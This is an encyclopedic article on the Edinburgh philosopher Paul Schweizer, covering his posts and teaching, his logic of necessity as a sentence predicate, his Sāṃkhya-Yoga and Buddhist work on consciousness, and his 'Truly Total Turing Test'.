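# Paul Schweizer: career and work of an Edinburgh philosopher of mind, logic and computation

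## Schweizer's education, posts, teaching and publications

Paul Schweizer is a philosopher of mind, logic and computation at the University of Edinburgh. His post is in the School of Informatics, the university's computer science department, but the courses he has taught belong to Philosophy. He began publishing in 1987, on the logic of necessity. In the early 1990s he turned to consciousness, drawing on classical Indian thought as well as Western literature. Later that decade he turned to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. Since the mid-1990s he has also written about the conditions a physical thing, such as a brain or a laptop, must meet to be carrying out a computation.

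### Doctorate and posts

Schweizer received his doctorate from the University of California, Irvine. His dissertation, *A Metalinguistic Interpretation of Modality* (1989), is a work of formal logic about whether "is necessary" can serve as a predicate of sentences. The *School Of Informatics* page on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists an earlier paper of his on necessity, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 1987.

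The catalogue record for Schweizer's dissertation names no supervisor, and his university profiles give neither his earlier degrees nor the year he came to Edinburgh. He was certainly there by 2010/11, when he was organising first-year logic. The University of Edinburgh's *Informatics Report Series*, a numbered run of papers from the school, includes one of his papers dated 1998 and two dated 2001, but this does not show that he was in Edinburgh by 1998. The 1998 paper is number 0553 and the two from 2001 are 0410 and 0415, so the school seems to have entered the oldest paper last, and the dates are probably those of the papers themselves.

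His University of Edinburgh staff page, *Dr Paul Schweizer* (24 October 2024), lists him as a Senior Lecturer, a British academic grade above lecturer and below professor, in the Institute for Language, Cognition and Computation, a research institute in the School of Informatics. The Centre for South Asian Studies also lists him as a Senior Lecturer in *Dr Paul Schweizer*, an undated profile that was online in April 2026. There he gives his general fields as computing and philosophy, philosophical logic, and the theoretical foundations of cognitive science and AI. He adds that he is "very interested" in Hindu and Buddhist theories of consciousness, mind and self, and in problems that classical Indian thinkers raised about language, such as how a string of words forms a single sentence and how a term can have meaning when it refers to nothing.

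### Teaching and students

The University of Edinburgh's catalogue lists Schweizer as the organiser of *Logic 1*, a first-year introduction to formal logic, in 2010/11 and 2011/12. In 2010/11 the course covered truth tables, deduction, relations and identity. By 2013/14 the catalogue listed Brian Rabern as the organiser.

The more advanced course under his name covers the limits of formal systems and computers. The University of Edinburgh's 2015/16 entry for *Logic, Computability and Incompleteness* names him as the teacher and lists ten topics, most of them tied to chapters of George Boolos and Richard Jeffrey's textbook *Computability and Logic*. Students start with the sizes of infinite sets and with diagonalisation, a technique for showing that some of those sets are too large to list. They then study Turing machines, Alan Turing's idealised computers, which read and write symbols on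 a tape by following a finite table of rules. Next they prove that no such machine can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. It follows that no mechanical procedure can sort the valid formulas of first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some") from the invalid ones.

The second half of the course reaches Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. The first shows that any consistent formal theory that contains enough arithmetic, and whose axioms a machine could list, leaves some arithmetical sentence neither provable nor refutable. The main tool is the diagonal lemma. For any property the theory can express, the lemma supplies a sentence provably equivalent to the claim that this very sentence has the property. Schweizer knew the lemma from his dissertation, which had to avoid the contradictions that the lemma produces.

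The third course is comparative. The University of Edinburgh catalogue lists Schweizer as its organiser by 2020/21, and the undergraduate version was on the timetable for 2023/24, according to the university's *Indian Philosophies of Mind and Language*. The syllabus closely follows his publications. Students compare Buddhist analyses of the self with David Hume's, and the mind-body theory of the Sāṃkhya-Yoga school with Western dualism. They also study the Advaita Vedānta idea of a consciousness that has no object. Schweizer has published on Buddhist epistemology, on Sāṃkhya-Yoga (twice) and on Advaita. The course also covers terms that refer to nothing, the subject of a conference paper he gave in 2015.

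In 2024/25 Mazviita Chirimuuta organised the Edinburgh course closest to Schweizer's research on computation. The University of Edinburgh's *The Computational Mind* describes this undergraduate course, which is about whether thought, perception and even emotion are kinds of computation.

It is unclear whether Schweizer still holds his post in late 2026. The University of Edinburgh's *Logic, Computability and Incompleteness* lists him as organiser of that advanced logic course in 2022/23, when it did not run, and next in 2024/25, when it was timetabled. The 2025/26 entry lists Wolfgang Schwarz as organiser, and Schwarz also appears in the undergraduate entry for 2026/27. However, the postgraduate version of the University of Edinburgh's *Indian Philosophies of Mind and Language* still listed Schweizer as organiser in 2025/26, though the course did not run. The University of Edinburgh's *Courses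 Running in the 2026/2027 Session*, which covers Informatics and was current in mid-November 2026, does not include his name, but this is weak evidence because the courses he is known to have organised were all in Philosophy. Retirement, leave or a change of duties would each be consistent with these records.

The University of Edinburgh's placement record for philosophy PhDs, *What our PhD students did next*, lists Schweizer on two supervisory teams, in a supporting role on both. Eugene Philalithis, in the 2017–18 group, wrote on how words pick out objects, with Andy Clark, Holly Branigan and Alistair Isaac as the other supervisors. Anthony Pasqualoni, in the 2015–16 group, wrote on the method of collection and division in Plato's dialogues, with Inna Kupreeva as lead supervisor. Schweizer was also internal examiner for Dohyoung Kim's 2013–14 thesis on deliberation in Aristotle. Two of these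 three theses are in ancient philosophy, a field in which he has no listed publications. The record would not include any doctoral students he may have had in Informatics.

### Publications

Schweizer has no known co-authors on his philosophical work. PhilPeople lists 19 of his publications from 1987 to 2020, and the *Paul Schweizer* page of the computer science bibliography dblp adds seven more, including a 2001 article in the philosophy journal *Synthese* and a 1991 conference paper on the logic of knowledge and belief. He is the sole author of all 26. Neither list is complete, since both omit a 2001 paper on quantification in the school's report series.

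The dblp page appears to mix in work by other people called Paul Schweizer. Its two co-authored entries are both far from his subjects. One is a 1989 conference paper with R. Dixon, T. McKee and M. Vaughan on a fast way of selecting the right procedure in programming languages with multiple inheritance. The other is a 2020 article with Severin Halder and Boris Michel on editing a collection of activist maps. Judging mainly by the subjects and co-authors, both are probably by namesakes, though no source confirms this. PhilPeople omits both, but that is weak evidence because it also omits the *Synthese* article, which the Informatics report series confirms as his.

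He has published most often in *Minds and Machines*, a journal on philosophy and artificial intelligence. Seven of his pieces appeared there over 25 years, and five were full articles.

| Year | Title | Kind | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | "Intentionality, qualia, and mind/brain identity" | Article, 24 pages | Whether mind and brain are identical, given that thoughts are about things and experiences have a felt quality |
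| 1996 | "Physicalism, functionalism and conscious thought" | Article, 27 pages | Whether physical or functional theories can account for conscious thinking |
| 1998 | "The Truly Total Turing Test" | Article, 10 pages | A stricter test of machine intelligence |
| 2000 | Review of James Trefil's *Are We Unique?* | Book review, 5 pages | A popular book on what sets human intelligence apart |
| 2002 | "Consciousness and Computation" | Note, 2 pages | How consciousness relates to computation |
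| 2012 | "The Externalist Foundations of a Truly Total Turing Test" | Article, 22 pages | The 1998 test and the view that meaning depends partly on the world outside the head |
| 2019 | "Triviality Arguments Reconsidered" | Article, 22 pages | The objection that almost anything implements almost any computation |

### Ideas behind the later work

Most of these papers respond to the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is, or is best explained as, computation carried out by the brain. Computation here means changing symbols according to fixed rules that depend only on the symbols' form. A pocket calculator, for example, can add correctly without knowing what "7" stands for. The theory is appealing because it offers a mechanical account of reasoning. If rules based only on form can lead reliably from true premises to true conclusions, then a brain that follows such rules can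 reason without an inner agent to read the symbols.

People who hold the computational theory of mind often also accept a broader doctrine, functionalism. Functionalists hold that a state is a pain because of its role: bodily damage tends to cause it, and it tends to cause distress and efforts to escape. The material does not matter, so a creature with a very different nervous system, or a robot, could be in pain if something inside it played that role. The computational theory adds that the relevant roles are those of states in a program. If both views are right, running the right program is enough for having a mind. Qualia, the felt qualities of experience, are a problem for this conclusion. It seems conceivable that two people could have states with exactly the same role while ripe tomatoes look to one of them the way grass looks to the other. In that case, the role does not fully account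 for what the experience is like.

The Turing test assesses behaviour, not inner workings. Turing proposed it in 1950, in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", to replace the question whether machines can think, which he thought too vague to discuss. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. Philosophers have disagreed ever since about what passing would establish. On one reading, being intelligent just means being able to pass. On a more cautious reading, passing is good evidence of intelligence, but further facts about the machine could overturn that evidence. The complaint that typed conversation is too narrow a sample of what minds do led Stevan Harnad,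 and then Schweizer, to propose harder tests.

In his 1980 paper "Minds, Brains, and Programs", John Searle uses the Chinese Room to argue that a machine could pass the Turing test and still understand nothing. He imagines himself in a closed room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. He looks up their shapes in the rulebook and passes out the shapes it prescribes, and his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running the program would do, yet he does not understand Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program cannot by itself be enough for understanding.

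The most common answer to Searle is that he is only one part of the system, and the whole system (man, rulebook and notes) may understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle replied that if he memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and would still understand nothing. His critics do not accept this, because a system running inside a man's head might understand things that the man does not. Another answer is to give the program a robot body with cameras and limbs, so that its symbols have some connection with the things they stand for. Searle responded that the camera signals would reach him as more meaningless shapes.

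Both sides of that dispute assume that the room is running a program. Schweizer's later work is about what running a program involves. Don Berkich introduces the problem in the opening chapter of Berkich and d'Alfonso's *On the Cognitive, Ethical, and Scientific Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a conference volume to which Schweizer also contributed. Berkich's example is a piece of quartz carved to look like a smartphone. Unlike a real phone, the carving plainly does not compute. But if a thing computes whenever its physical states can be matched, one after another, with the states of some abstract computation, then any sufficiently complex object computes, including the quartz and the paint drying on a wall. Learning that the brain is a computer would then no longer be informative.

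## Work in logic from 1987: necessity as a predicate of sentences

Schweizer's first publications concern the logical grammar of "necessarily". In "Necessarily, eight is greater than seven", the adverb attaches to a complete sentence and forms a longer one, as "not" does. Modal logic, the formal study of necessity and possibility, usually follows this pattern by writing an operator, the box, in front of a formula, as in □A. English also allows "'Eight is greater than seven' is necessary". Here the subject is the name of a sentence, formed with quotation marks, and "is necessary" is a predicate like "is long" or "is true". Schweizer writes this predicate as N, so N('A') attributes necessity to the sentence A.

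The American philosopher W. V. Quine thought the predicate much the safer of the two. Logic normally allows us to swap two names for the same thing, and Quine collected cases where the swap fails. One in *Notes on Existence and Necessity* concerns the painter Barbarelli, known as Giorgione ("big George"). Giorgione was so called because of his size, but it is false that Barbarelli was so called because of his size. Quine's remedy was to make the implicit quotation explicit, by saying that Giorgione was called "Giorgione" because of his size. Only the first occurrence of the name now refers to the man, and it can be swapped safely.

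Necessity causes the same trouble. The number of planets is eight, and eight is necessarily greater than seven, but there could have been fewer planets. If necessity belongs to quoted sentences, this is no surprise, since changing the words inside the quotation marks gives us a different sentence. In "Three Grades of Modal Involvement" (1953), Quine therefore ranked a "semantical predicate" of sentences as the least objectionable way to express necessity. He ranked an operator on complete sentences second, and an operator inside the reach of a quantifier, as in "something is such that necessarily it is greater than seven", last. Schweizer took up Quine's phrase and his preferred option in *Necessity viewed as a semantical predicate* (1987).

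### Montague's contradiction

By then most logicians thought the option closed. Richard Montague had published a proof in 1963 that the predicate leads to inconsistency, given assumptions that look harmless. Take a theory with enough arithmetic to give every sentence a code number and to prove basic facts about those codes. Let 'A' be the numeral for A's code. Then add two principles about necessity:

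- the schema "if N('A') then A", for every sentence A;
- the rule that whenever the theory proves A, it also proves N('A').

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D for which the theory proves "D if and only if not N('D')". In effect, D is equivalent to the claim that D is not necessary. A contradiction follows in five steps.

1. By the schema, if N('D') then D.
2. By the construction of D, if D then not N('D').
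3. So if N('D') then not N('D'), which means that N('D') is false. The theory has proved "not N('D')".
4. That sentence is equivalent to D, so the theory has also proved D.
5. By the rule, the theory proves N('D'), which contradicts step 3.

The argument resembles the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true"), but it relies on weaker assumptions. The liar depends on two principles about truth: if A is true then A, and if A then A is true. The second does not hold for necessity, because many truths could have been otherwise. Montague discovered that a much weaker rule, covering only what the theory can prove, is enough to produce a contradiction. In *On the Benefits of a Reduction of Modal Predicates to Modal Operators*, the Oxford logician Halbach runs the argument for knowledge, using a sentence equivalent to the claim that nobody knows it.

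The box avoids this problem because it must be followed by a formula, not a code number, so the diagonal lemma cannot be applied to it. According to Halbach (2020), in *Modal Predicates*, logicians pursued both approaches until the 1960s, when Montague's theorem helped make the operator approach dominant. Possible-worlds semantics was an even bigger factor. Saul Kripke and others developed it for operators, and the predicate approach had no equivalent.

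### Two ways to block the proof

In his dissertation, *A Metalinguistic Interpretation of Modality*, Schweizer replies that Montague drew a very general conclusion from very specific background assumptions. The two most important are that sentences are named by terms whose structure the theory can analyse, and that the modal principles apply to every sentence of the language. Schweizer drops each in turn.

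Its first method names each sentence with a quotation name, a single symbol with no parts, instead of a numeral. The diagonal lemma uses the arithmetical properties of numerals to build a sentence containing a description of its own code, and this construction doesn't work on names without parts. *A syntactical approach to modality* (1992), Schweizer's fullest published statement of the idea, arranges quotation names in levels. Sentences without N come first, then sentences that apply N to names of those, and so on. A sentence can quote only sentences from lower levels, so no sentence can contain its own quotation name. The language still has numerals, and D can still be written with them, but the modal principles apply only to quotation names.

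The second method keeps the numerals and restricts the principles. D exists, and the theory proves that D is equivalent to "not N('D')", but Schweizer admits instances of the modal schemas only for a sublanguage that matches the hierarchy of the first method. D lies outside that sublanguage, so "If N('D') then D" is not an axiom, and Montague's proof stops at its first step. In the dissertation, Schweizer calls such sentences "modally inert".

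Either restriction preserves all of ordinary modal logic. A simple translation turns boxes into predicates. It leaves "not", "if" and the quantifiers alone and replaces each □A with N applied to a name of A's translation, so □□A becomes N('N('A')'). The 1992 paper proves both systems equivalent to the standard operator logic. This result refutes Montague's conclusion that anyone who treats necessity as a predicate must give up nearly all of modal logic.

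Every formula with boxes has an innermost layer with no box in it, so if we remove the boxes one at a time we eventually reach a sentence that is not about necessity. We never reach one with D, because to find out whether D is true we must ask whether D is necessary, which brings us back to D. Schweizer concludes that when Montague applied the schemas to sentences like D, which have no counterpart in the operator language, he added new and much stronger axioms rather than just carrying modal logic over into a new notation.

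The diagnosis seems right but incomplete. "If D is necessary, then D" sounds as undeniable as any other instance of the schema, and whatever makes the schema plausible applies to self-referential sentences too. Schweizer's systems neither assert nor deny this instance. The best defence is that tracing what D depends on never leads to a fact outside D. We became confident in the schema by considering sentences that do rest on such facts, so that confidence gives us little reason to extend the schema to D.

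Brian Skyrms had used a hierarchy of languages to interpret modal logic in 1978, before Schweizer did. In the 1980s, Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque showed that a predicate for knowledge is consistent if its axioms cover only the counterparts of operator formulas, an approach close to Schweizer's second method. Schweizer's *Quantified Quinean S5* (1993) cites both works.

### Modal logic without possible worlds

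In possible-worlds semantics, □A is true at a world when A is true at every world that is possible relative to it. Philosophers have long argued about what these worlds are. The dissertation's second main conclusion is that standard modal logic does not need them.

The alternative uses only the models of ordinary first-order logic. Such a model consists of a set of objects and an assignment that gives each name an object and each predicate the set of things it applies to. "Fido is brown" is true in a model if the object assigned to "Fido" belongs to the set assigned to "brown". Schweizer treats N the same way. N('A') is true if the sentence A belongs to the set assigned to N. Necessity comes in only when we decide which sentences belong to that set. A sentence belongs if it is true in every model in a suitable class of alternative models. Because the sentences are arranged in levels, we can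 avoid circularity by deciding first which sentences without N belong, then which sentences one level up belong, and so on.

The claim holds up technically, since first-order logic needs its models anyway and Schweizer adds no new kind of entity. How much it achieves philosophically is less clear. The method still involves checking what is true in every one of a range of alternatives, and in *Free Logic and Quantification in Syntactic Modal Contexts*, Schweizer (2001) himself describes the alternative models as standing in for possible worlds. Someone who already regarded Kripke's worlds as mere points in a mathematical structure had little to eliminate.

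Choosing the models is also a problem. Many philosophers hold that water is necessarily H2O, but first-order logic allows a model to assign different sets to "water" and "H2O". To make the sentence necessary, we would have to exclude such models, and the obvious reason for excluding them is that they represent nothing possible, which assumes the notion we wanted to explain. The approach works best for logical necessity, truth in all models, which is also the kind Quine found least troubling.

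### Knowledge, quantifiers and free logic

Schweizer (1991), in *A Metalinguistic Treatment of Epistemic Contexts*, presented the approach at a conference on knowledge representation, the branch of AI concerned with how programs store facts and reason from them. Predicates are attractive there because a program may need to reason that one person knows something another does not, which involves quantifying over the things known. But Montague's argument applies to knowledge as much as to necessity. Nobody knows everything that a theory can prove, but the proof of D is short, and anyone who follows it would seem to know D. The argument as it stands does not apply to belief, because people can believe falsehoods, so the schema fails. However, Richmond Thomason had shown in 1980 that some plausible principles about an ideally rational believer absurdly imply that this person believes everything.

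The 1993 paper moved on to quantified S5. S5 is the modal logic in which whatever is possible is necessarily possible, and the quantified version adds "all" and "some". Necessity is difficult to treat as a predicate here. "Each molecule in the glass is such that necessarily it contains hydrogen" has a quantifier outside the modal word and a variable, "it", inside. With an operator, we can write this as "for every x, if Px then □Qx". If we replace the box with a predicate of quoted formulas, the last part becomes N('Qx'). As Halbach points out, the x is now only part of a name. The quantifier cannot bind it, just as it cannot bind the letter x in "xylophone".

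Statements of this form, in which necessity belongs to a thing however we describe it, are called de re, and they were Quine's third and worst grade. Schweizer kept them, though a logician who shared all of Quine's objections could have left them out. He claimed in 2001 that his predicate system captures exactly the theorems of quantified S5, including de re theorems such as "for every x, if necessarily Qx, then Qx".

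The 2001 paper also deals with existence. Classical logic requires every name to stand for something in the range of the quantifiers, and free logic drops that requirement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Logic* (2010) explains. Classical logic proves of any given thing that something is identical to it, and modal logic then makes whatever is provable necessary. The result, which Bacon sets out in *Quantificational logic and empty names*, is that necessarily everything is necessarily identical to something, so nobody could have failed to exist. The usual solution is to weaken the logic of the quantifiers. Schweizer argues that Kripke's original system already had free-logic assumptions built in, and he uses models of free logic as his alternatives, so that a person who exists in one model can be missing from another.

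### What the restrictions cost

The later literature has mostly defended modal predicates for their extra expressive power, a reason that does not fit well with Schweizer's project. Halbach and Welch, in *Necessities and necessary truths*, give the example "All laws of physics are necessary". With a predicate, this is easy to write as "for every x, if x is a law of physics, then x is necessary". With an operator, it cannot be written directly, because "□x" is as ungrammatical as "not x" when x stands for a thing. Halbach, Leitgeb and Welch, in *Possible-Worlds Semantics for Modal Notions Conceived as Predicates*, also count this expressive power as the predicate's main advantage.

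Schweizer, however, secured consistency by restricting the predicate until it matched the operator. If the predicate does only what the operator does, it is hard to see why anyone should replace a simple box with a hierarchy of names. This objection is strong against the first method, whose principles apply only to individual quotation names and don't cover general claims.

It is weaker against the second, where N is still a predicate that can take a variable, so "all laws of physics are necessary" remains a proper sentence. The laws of physics presumably do not mention necessity, so they all fall within the sublanguage where Schweizer's axioms apply. The same is true of the theorems of arithmetic and of most other things that philosophers want to generalise about. But the system cannot state its central principle, that whatever is necessary is true, as a single sentence. It has only the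 schema, one instance at a time. Halbach makes the same complaint about operator logic, because people who reject a principle need to be able to deny it, and a schema cannot be negated. Adding a truth predicate would solve this, but it would bring back the liar paradox.

In their 2003 paper, Halbach, Leitgeb and Welch keep the self-referential sentences and give the necessity predicate its own possible-worlds semantics. But if every world is possible relative to itself, as S5 requires, the schema and the rule both hold without restriction, and Montague's contradiction follows. A logician can therefore have S5 with restricted principles, as Schweizer does, or unrestricted principles with a weaker logic. Schweizer's choice is the sensible one for showing that Quine's preferred reading can support ordinary modal logic.

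A more awkward problem arises when a theory has two such predicates. Halbach takes "is necessary" and "is a priori" (knowable without evidence from experience) and applies the principles for each only to sentences that do not contain that predicate. Either set of principles is consistent on its own. Now let E be a sentence equivalent to "'E is necessary' is not a priori". Suppose "E is necessary" is a priori. Then E is false. But whatever is a priori is true, so E is necessary, and hence true. This contradiction shows that "E is necessary" is not a priori, which proves E. Since E is proved, it is necessary, and since that too is proved, "E is necessary" is a priori, which contradicts the previous result.

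Schweizer treated necessity and knowledge in separate papers, and this argument works against restrictions drawn up separately. A single hierarchy covering both predicates would exclude E, which leads back to itself through a second predicate, but would still allow "it is a priori that it is necessary that two and two make four". Halbach worried that with tighter restrictions nobody could develop a theory of one modal notion without taking account of all the others, which may be endless in number. In that paper he preferred to treat them all as operators and keep truth as the only predicate, so that "all laws are necessary" becomes "all laws are necessarily true". By 2020 he was arguing for treating them all as predicates.

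PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, has counted only nine citations of Schweizer's 1992 article and three of the one from 1987. Stern argues in *Toward Predicate Approaches to Modality* that any satisfactory account of modality must face the paradoxes, whether it treats modal notions as operators or predicates. This agrees with Schweizer's view that the operator avoided paradox only because its language was weak. Laan (2025), in an Oxford thesis titled *Modal syntactic predicates and their semantics*, finds that philosophers still neglect the predicate approach because of Montague, and calls this unwarranted. Laan also examines Stern's attempt to avoid paradox by blocking diagonalisation, and counts de re statements among its difficulties.

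### Fregean senses and empty names

Two other papers deal with how words refer to things. Gottlob Frege held that a word has a sense, an abstract way of presenting its object, and that speakers grasp this sense, which determines what the word refers to. Hilary Putnam objected in the 1970s that two people could be in the same psychological state and still refer to different things. For example, people on a distant planet where a different liquid is called "water" might have the same thoughts as us when they use the word, but they would mean that other liquid. Schweizer (1991), in *Blind grasping and Fregean senses*, replies that this objection does not work against Frege, who held that senses exist outside the mind. Schweizer argues that grasping a sense is like perceiving something, and its effect on us may not be enough to identify its cause. Two people could therefore be in the same inner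 state but in contact with different senses. This saves Frege from Putnam's argument, but it requires a kind of perception in which abstract objects, usually thought to have no effects, act on the mind.

Schweizer returned to free logic in a 2015 conference paper on negative existentials and non-denoting terms. "Pegasus does not exist" is true, but if "Pegasus" names nothing, it is hard to say what the sentence is about. After surveying Western treatments, Schweizer compares two Indian schools that disagreed over such terms, the Yogācāra-Sautrāntika Buddhists and the Hindu Nyāya school. He then formalises the Buddhist theory of apoha, or exclusion, on which "cow" gets its meaning by ruling out whatever is not a cow. His system is a free logic with two domains. In systems of this type, the quantifiers range over an inner domain of existing things, and an outer domain supplies values for the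 empty terms. These Buddhists accepted few kinds of things as existing, so the outer domain fits their view only if its members are constructions of thought and not additional objects.

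## From 1993: consciousness, Indian philosophy and a stricter Turing test

In 1993 Schweizer published *Mind/Consciousness Dualism in Sāṅkhya-Yoga Philosophy*, which compares René Descartes with Sāṃkhya and Yoga, two allied schools of classical Hindu thought. Descartes divided the world into matter and mind, and counted conscious experience as part of the mind. The two schools also divide the world in two, but they class the mind as matter and separate only consciousness from it. In *Sāṃkhya-Yoga Philosophy and the Mind-Body Problem*, Schweizer (2019) returned to the comparison and argued that the Indian schools' division is better.

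### Mind without consciousness

Both kinds of dualism respond to the same difficulty. Physics describes the world in terms of what John Locke called primary qualities, such as shape and motion, and these seem to be enough to explain everything a brain does. The description leaves out experienced qualities such as the scent of a rose. So it seems consistent with science that brains could work exactly as they do in a universe without experience. Philosophers call the puzzle of why there is any experience the Hard Problem of consciousness.

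On Descartes' view, a decision to raise an arm happens outside the physical world, so it is hard to see how it could move the arm without violating conservation laws. Light and sound could not affect an immaterial mind either, so it is unclear how the mind's ideas could represent the things around it. Gottfried Leibniz suggested that the mental and physical realms run in parallel without interacting. But then every decision has to exist twice, in the brain and in the mind, and only the one in the brain moves the arm.

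In Sāṃkhya-Yoga, everything material is unconscious, including three mental faculties. Manas sorts raw sensation into recognisable objects and handles ordinary deliberation. Buddhi is the higher intellect. Ahamkāra, the ego, claims what the other two do as its own. Consciousness belongs to puruṣa, a pure awareness that has no parts and never changes, and each person has one. A thought becomes conscious when the light of puruṣa falls on it. This can happen because buddhi is made of very fine, transparent matter, unlike stones and tables, which are opaque. Schweizer compares experience to a stained glass window, whose pattern is there whether or not the sun shines through it.

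On this account a desire to raise an arm is a physical state, so how it moves the arm is no mystery. Perception is largely physical too. The senses produce structures in the mind that mirror the environment, and science can study this process much as it would study a robot's vision. This leaves dualism to explain only why some of these structures are conscious. Schweizer criticises Descartes for failing to distinguish the content of experience from our consciousness of it, when only consciousness gives us a strong reason to be dualists.

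On this view, consciousness has no effects. Schweizer accepts this and notes that Frank Jackson's modern dualism has the same consequence. But it is a more serious problem than he suggests. When a philosopher writes that matter cannot produce awareness, the unconscious material mind does all the thinking and writing, and it would have written the same sentence if puruṣa did not exist. The idea of illumination also needs explaining. We know of no physical property that would make brain tissue transparent to a non-physical light, so the old question of how the physical and non-physical are connected is still open.

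Schweizer ends the 2019 paper by suggesting that a theory with consciousness as the only basic reality, such as Advaita Vedānta, may do better than dualism or physicalism, the view that everything is physical. He thinks such a theory faces no counterpart to the Hard Problem, because matter could be an appearance within consciousness. This seems too quick, since the theory would still have to explain why different people's experiences agree so closely and why they fit physical laws that make no reference to experience. *Advaita and the Philosophy of Consciousness Without an Object* (Schweizer, 2020) examines the claim of the Advaita philosopher Śaṅkara that consciousness is ultimately not about anything. The phenomenological tradition in Western philosophy holds that this is impossible, because consciousness is always consciousness of something.

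Buddhist philosophers rejected the unchanging witness. Many held that everything, including awareness, lasts only for a moment before a similar successor replaces it. This is the background to Schweizer (1994), *Momentary Consciousness and Buddhist Epistemology*. The doctrine makes knowledge hard to explain, because if a pot causes my perception of it, that momentary pot has gone by the time the perception occurs. The Sautrāntika school answered that the perception carries a likeness of the vanished pot, from which we infer that the pot existed. Schweizer's references include *The Problems of Philosophy*, in which Bertrand Russell makes a similar inference from private sensations to physical objects.

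### Conscious thought as a secondary quality

Schweizer was also developing a theory of consciousness in Western terms. Schweizer (1994), in *Intentionality, Qualia, and Mind/Brain Identity*, argues that thinking something consciously is like seeing a colour. On Locke's account, red is a secondary quality. The red look of a tomato is the effect on us of the microscopic structure of its skin. Schweizer applies this idea to brain states, which also have a microscopic structure, and treats a conscious thought as the subjective effect of a brain state. The same brain state realises a state in an abstract computation. So when I notice that I am thinking about rain, I am noticing how that computational state appears to me.

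In the 1994 theory, as in Sāṃkhya-Yoga, unconscious machinery supplies the content of a thought, and consciousness is something further. Sāṃkhya-Yoga attributes consciousness to a separate substance, whereas the 1994 theory attributes it to the structure of the brain.

Cole (1994) criticised the theory at length in *Thought and Qualia*, published in the same issue of *Minds and Machines*. He objected that Schweizer had left consciousness as an unexplained secondary quality of neural events, and he defended the possibility of a functionalist account. In *Functionalism and Inverted Spectra* (1990), Cole had argued that functionalism makes a prediction about people who wear lenses that systematically change what they see. If experience depends on functional role, then once these people have adapted and behave normally again, things should look to them as they did before.

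Schweizer's reply, *Physicalism, Functionalism and Conscious Thought* (1996), defends what he calls weak type-physicalism. Type-physicalism ties each kind of experience to a kind of physical state rather than to a functional role. Schweizer claims that his view is more fine-grained, assumes less and leaves more room for empirical methods. He is right that it is more fine-grained, since a brain and a silicon chip might play the same role by different physical means, and only the physicalist can allow that their experiences differ.

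The empirical advantage is harder to see, since Cole's prediction is empirical too. Both sides also have to rely on the person wearing the lenses to say whether the colours have gone back to normal, and what that person says is part of the behaviour that has adapted. Cole's complaint about explanation still largely holds, because even a perfect match between kinds of experience and kinds of brain state would not explain why those brain states feel like anything.

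The two-page *Consciousness and Computation* (2002) added little to this exchange and may not be part of it. Its catalogue record has no abstract or references and does not show whether the piece is a comment, a letter or a short review.

### Testing a kind of mind

By the late 1990s Schweizer was asking what behaviour would show that a machine is intelligent. Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, had pointed out that nobody can directly check whether another body has a mind. We judge by what it does, and if it does everything that a body with a mind can do, we have no basis for doubting that it has one. Typed conversation is only part of what people can do, so Harnad proposed the Total Turing Test, which requires a robot that can also do whatever people can do in the physical world.

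In *The Truly Total Turing Test*, Schweizer (1998) argues that the Total Turing Test leaves out some of the evidence we have about one another, though it seems to use all of it. Humans created the setting of intelligent behaviour in which the robot performs, including its language and established customs, so they have shown that, as a cognitive type, they can produce such a setting. A single robot, or token, that copes well within it has not shown that its own type could do the same. Schweizer therefore wants to test whether the type could produce the kind of setting that humans supply in the other tests.

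Schweizer (2012), in *The Externalist Foundations of a Truly Total Turing Test*, illustrates the point with chess. A program may beat every human player, but it was humans, rather than the program's own type, who invented games, then chess, then the program.

Schweizer abbreviates his test to "4T", which is easy to confuse with Harnad's "T4". In Harnad's *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2000), T4 requires a machine to match us in the fine detail of its internal workings as well as in behaviour, whereas Schweizer's test involves no examination of the machine's internal workings.

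### The argument from Searle to communities of robots

In the 2012 paper, Schweizer arrives at this test through the debate over Searle's Chinese Room argument, which he thinks refutes at most the conversational test. Someone can believe that the mind is computational and still want a much harder test before calling a machine intelligent.

He agrees with Searle that the room as a whole does not understand Chinese, but his reason comes from Putnam. A person who understands "hamburger" can pick one out from a pizza and a kebab, and can follow spoken directions to a burger restaurant. The room can do neither, because it only turns symbols into other symbols and never connects them with food.

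A robot that passes the Total Turing Test can do both. Searle replied that a man inside the robot would still understand nothing. Daniel Dennett urged critics to consider the whole robot as a system, and Schweizer sides with Dennett. Nobody claimed that the man in the control room would understand Chinese. The robot's inputs are the scenes its cameras record and its outputs are movements, and the man has access to neither.

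Searle replied that he could in principle carry out the robot's entire operation himself and still not understand. Schweizer grants this for the sake of argument, but says that "Searle" now stands for two things, the conscious subject and the whole complex of body and brain. If someone tells Searle in Chinese to raise his right hand and hop on his left foot, the complex does so even though the conscious subject does not know what to do. Since the two differ in what they can do, the subject's ignorance does not show that the complex fails to understand.

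This is a good reply to Searle's inference, though, as Schweizer says, it does not show that the robot understands. He bases a different objection to the Total Turing Test on externalism, the view that meaning depends partly on things outside our heads. This is a change from 1991, when he defended Frege against Putnam's argument for that view.

Externalists give two reasons why what is in a speaker's head is not enough to determine what their words mean. The first is causal history. We mean water by "water" partly because we have drunk it and washed in it, whereas a robot fresh from the factory, with English already installed, has had no contact with it. The second is that we rely on other people. Most of us cannot tell gold from similar-looking minerals, but we can still talk about gold because our community includes experts who can. We can talk about Isaac Newton because a chain of speakers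 connects us to him.

Schweizer concedes that a robot might eventually satisfy both conditions by living among us. He compares such a robot to people from Earth who crash on the distant planet in Putnam's example. At first they still mean H2O by "water", but after years among the locals they plausibly mean the local liquid. So externalism leaves open the possibility that robots could mean something by their words, but it shows that passing the test does not guarantee this, because a robot might pass before it has the right history.

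Schweizer bases his case for testing types on an argument by Tyler Burge that even what a person believes depends on the surrounding community. Two people could be alike inside and have different beliefs about arthritis because their communities use the word differently. If so, Schweizer reasons, a robot's beliefs would depend on a language that humans made, and its mind would be a hybrid of artificial and human elements. To have an artificial mind in its own right, the robot would have to belong to a type that could create its own language.

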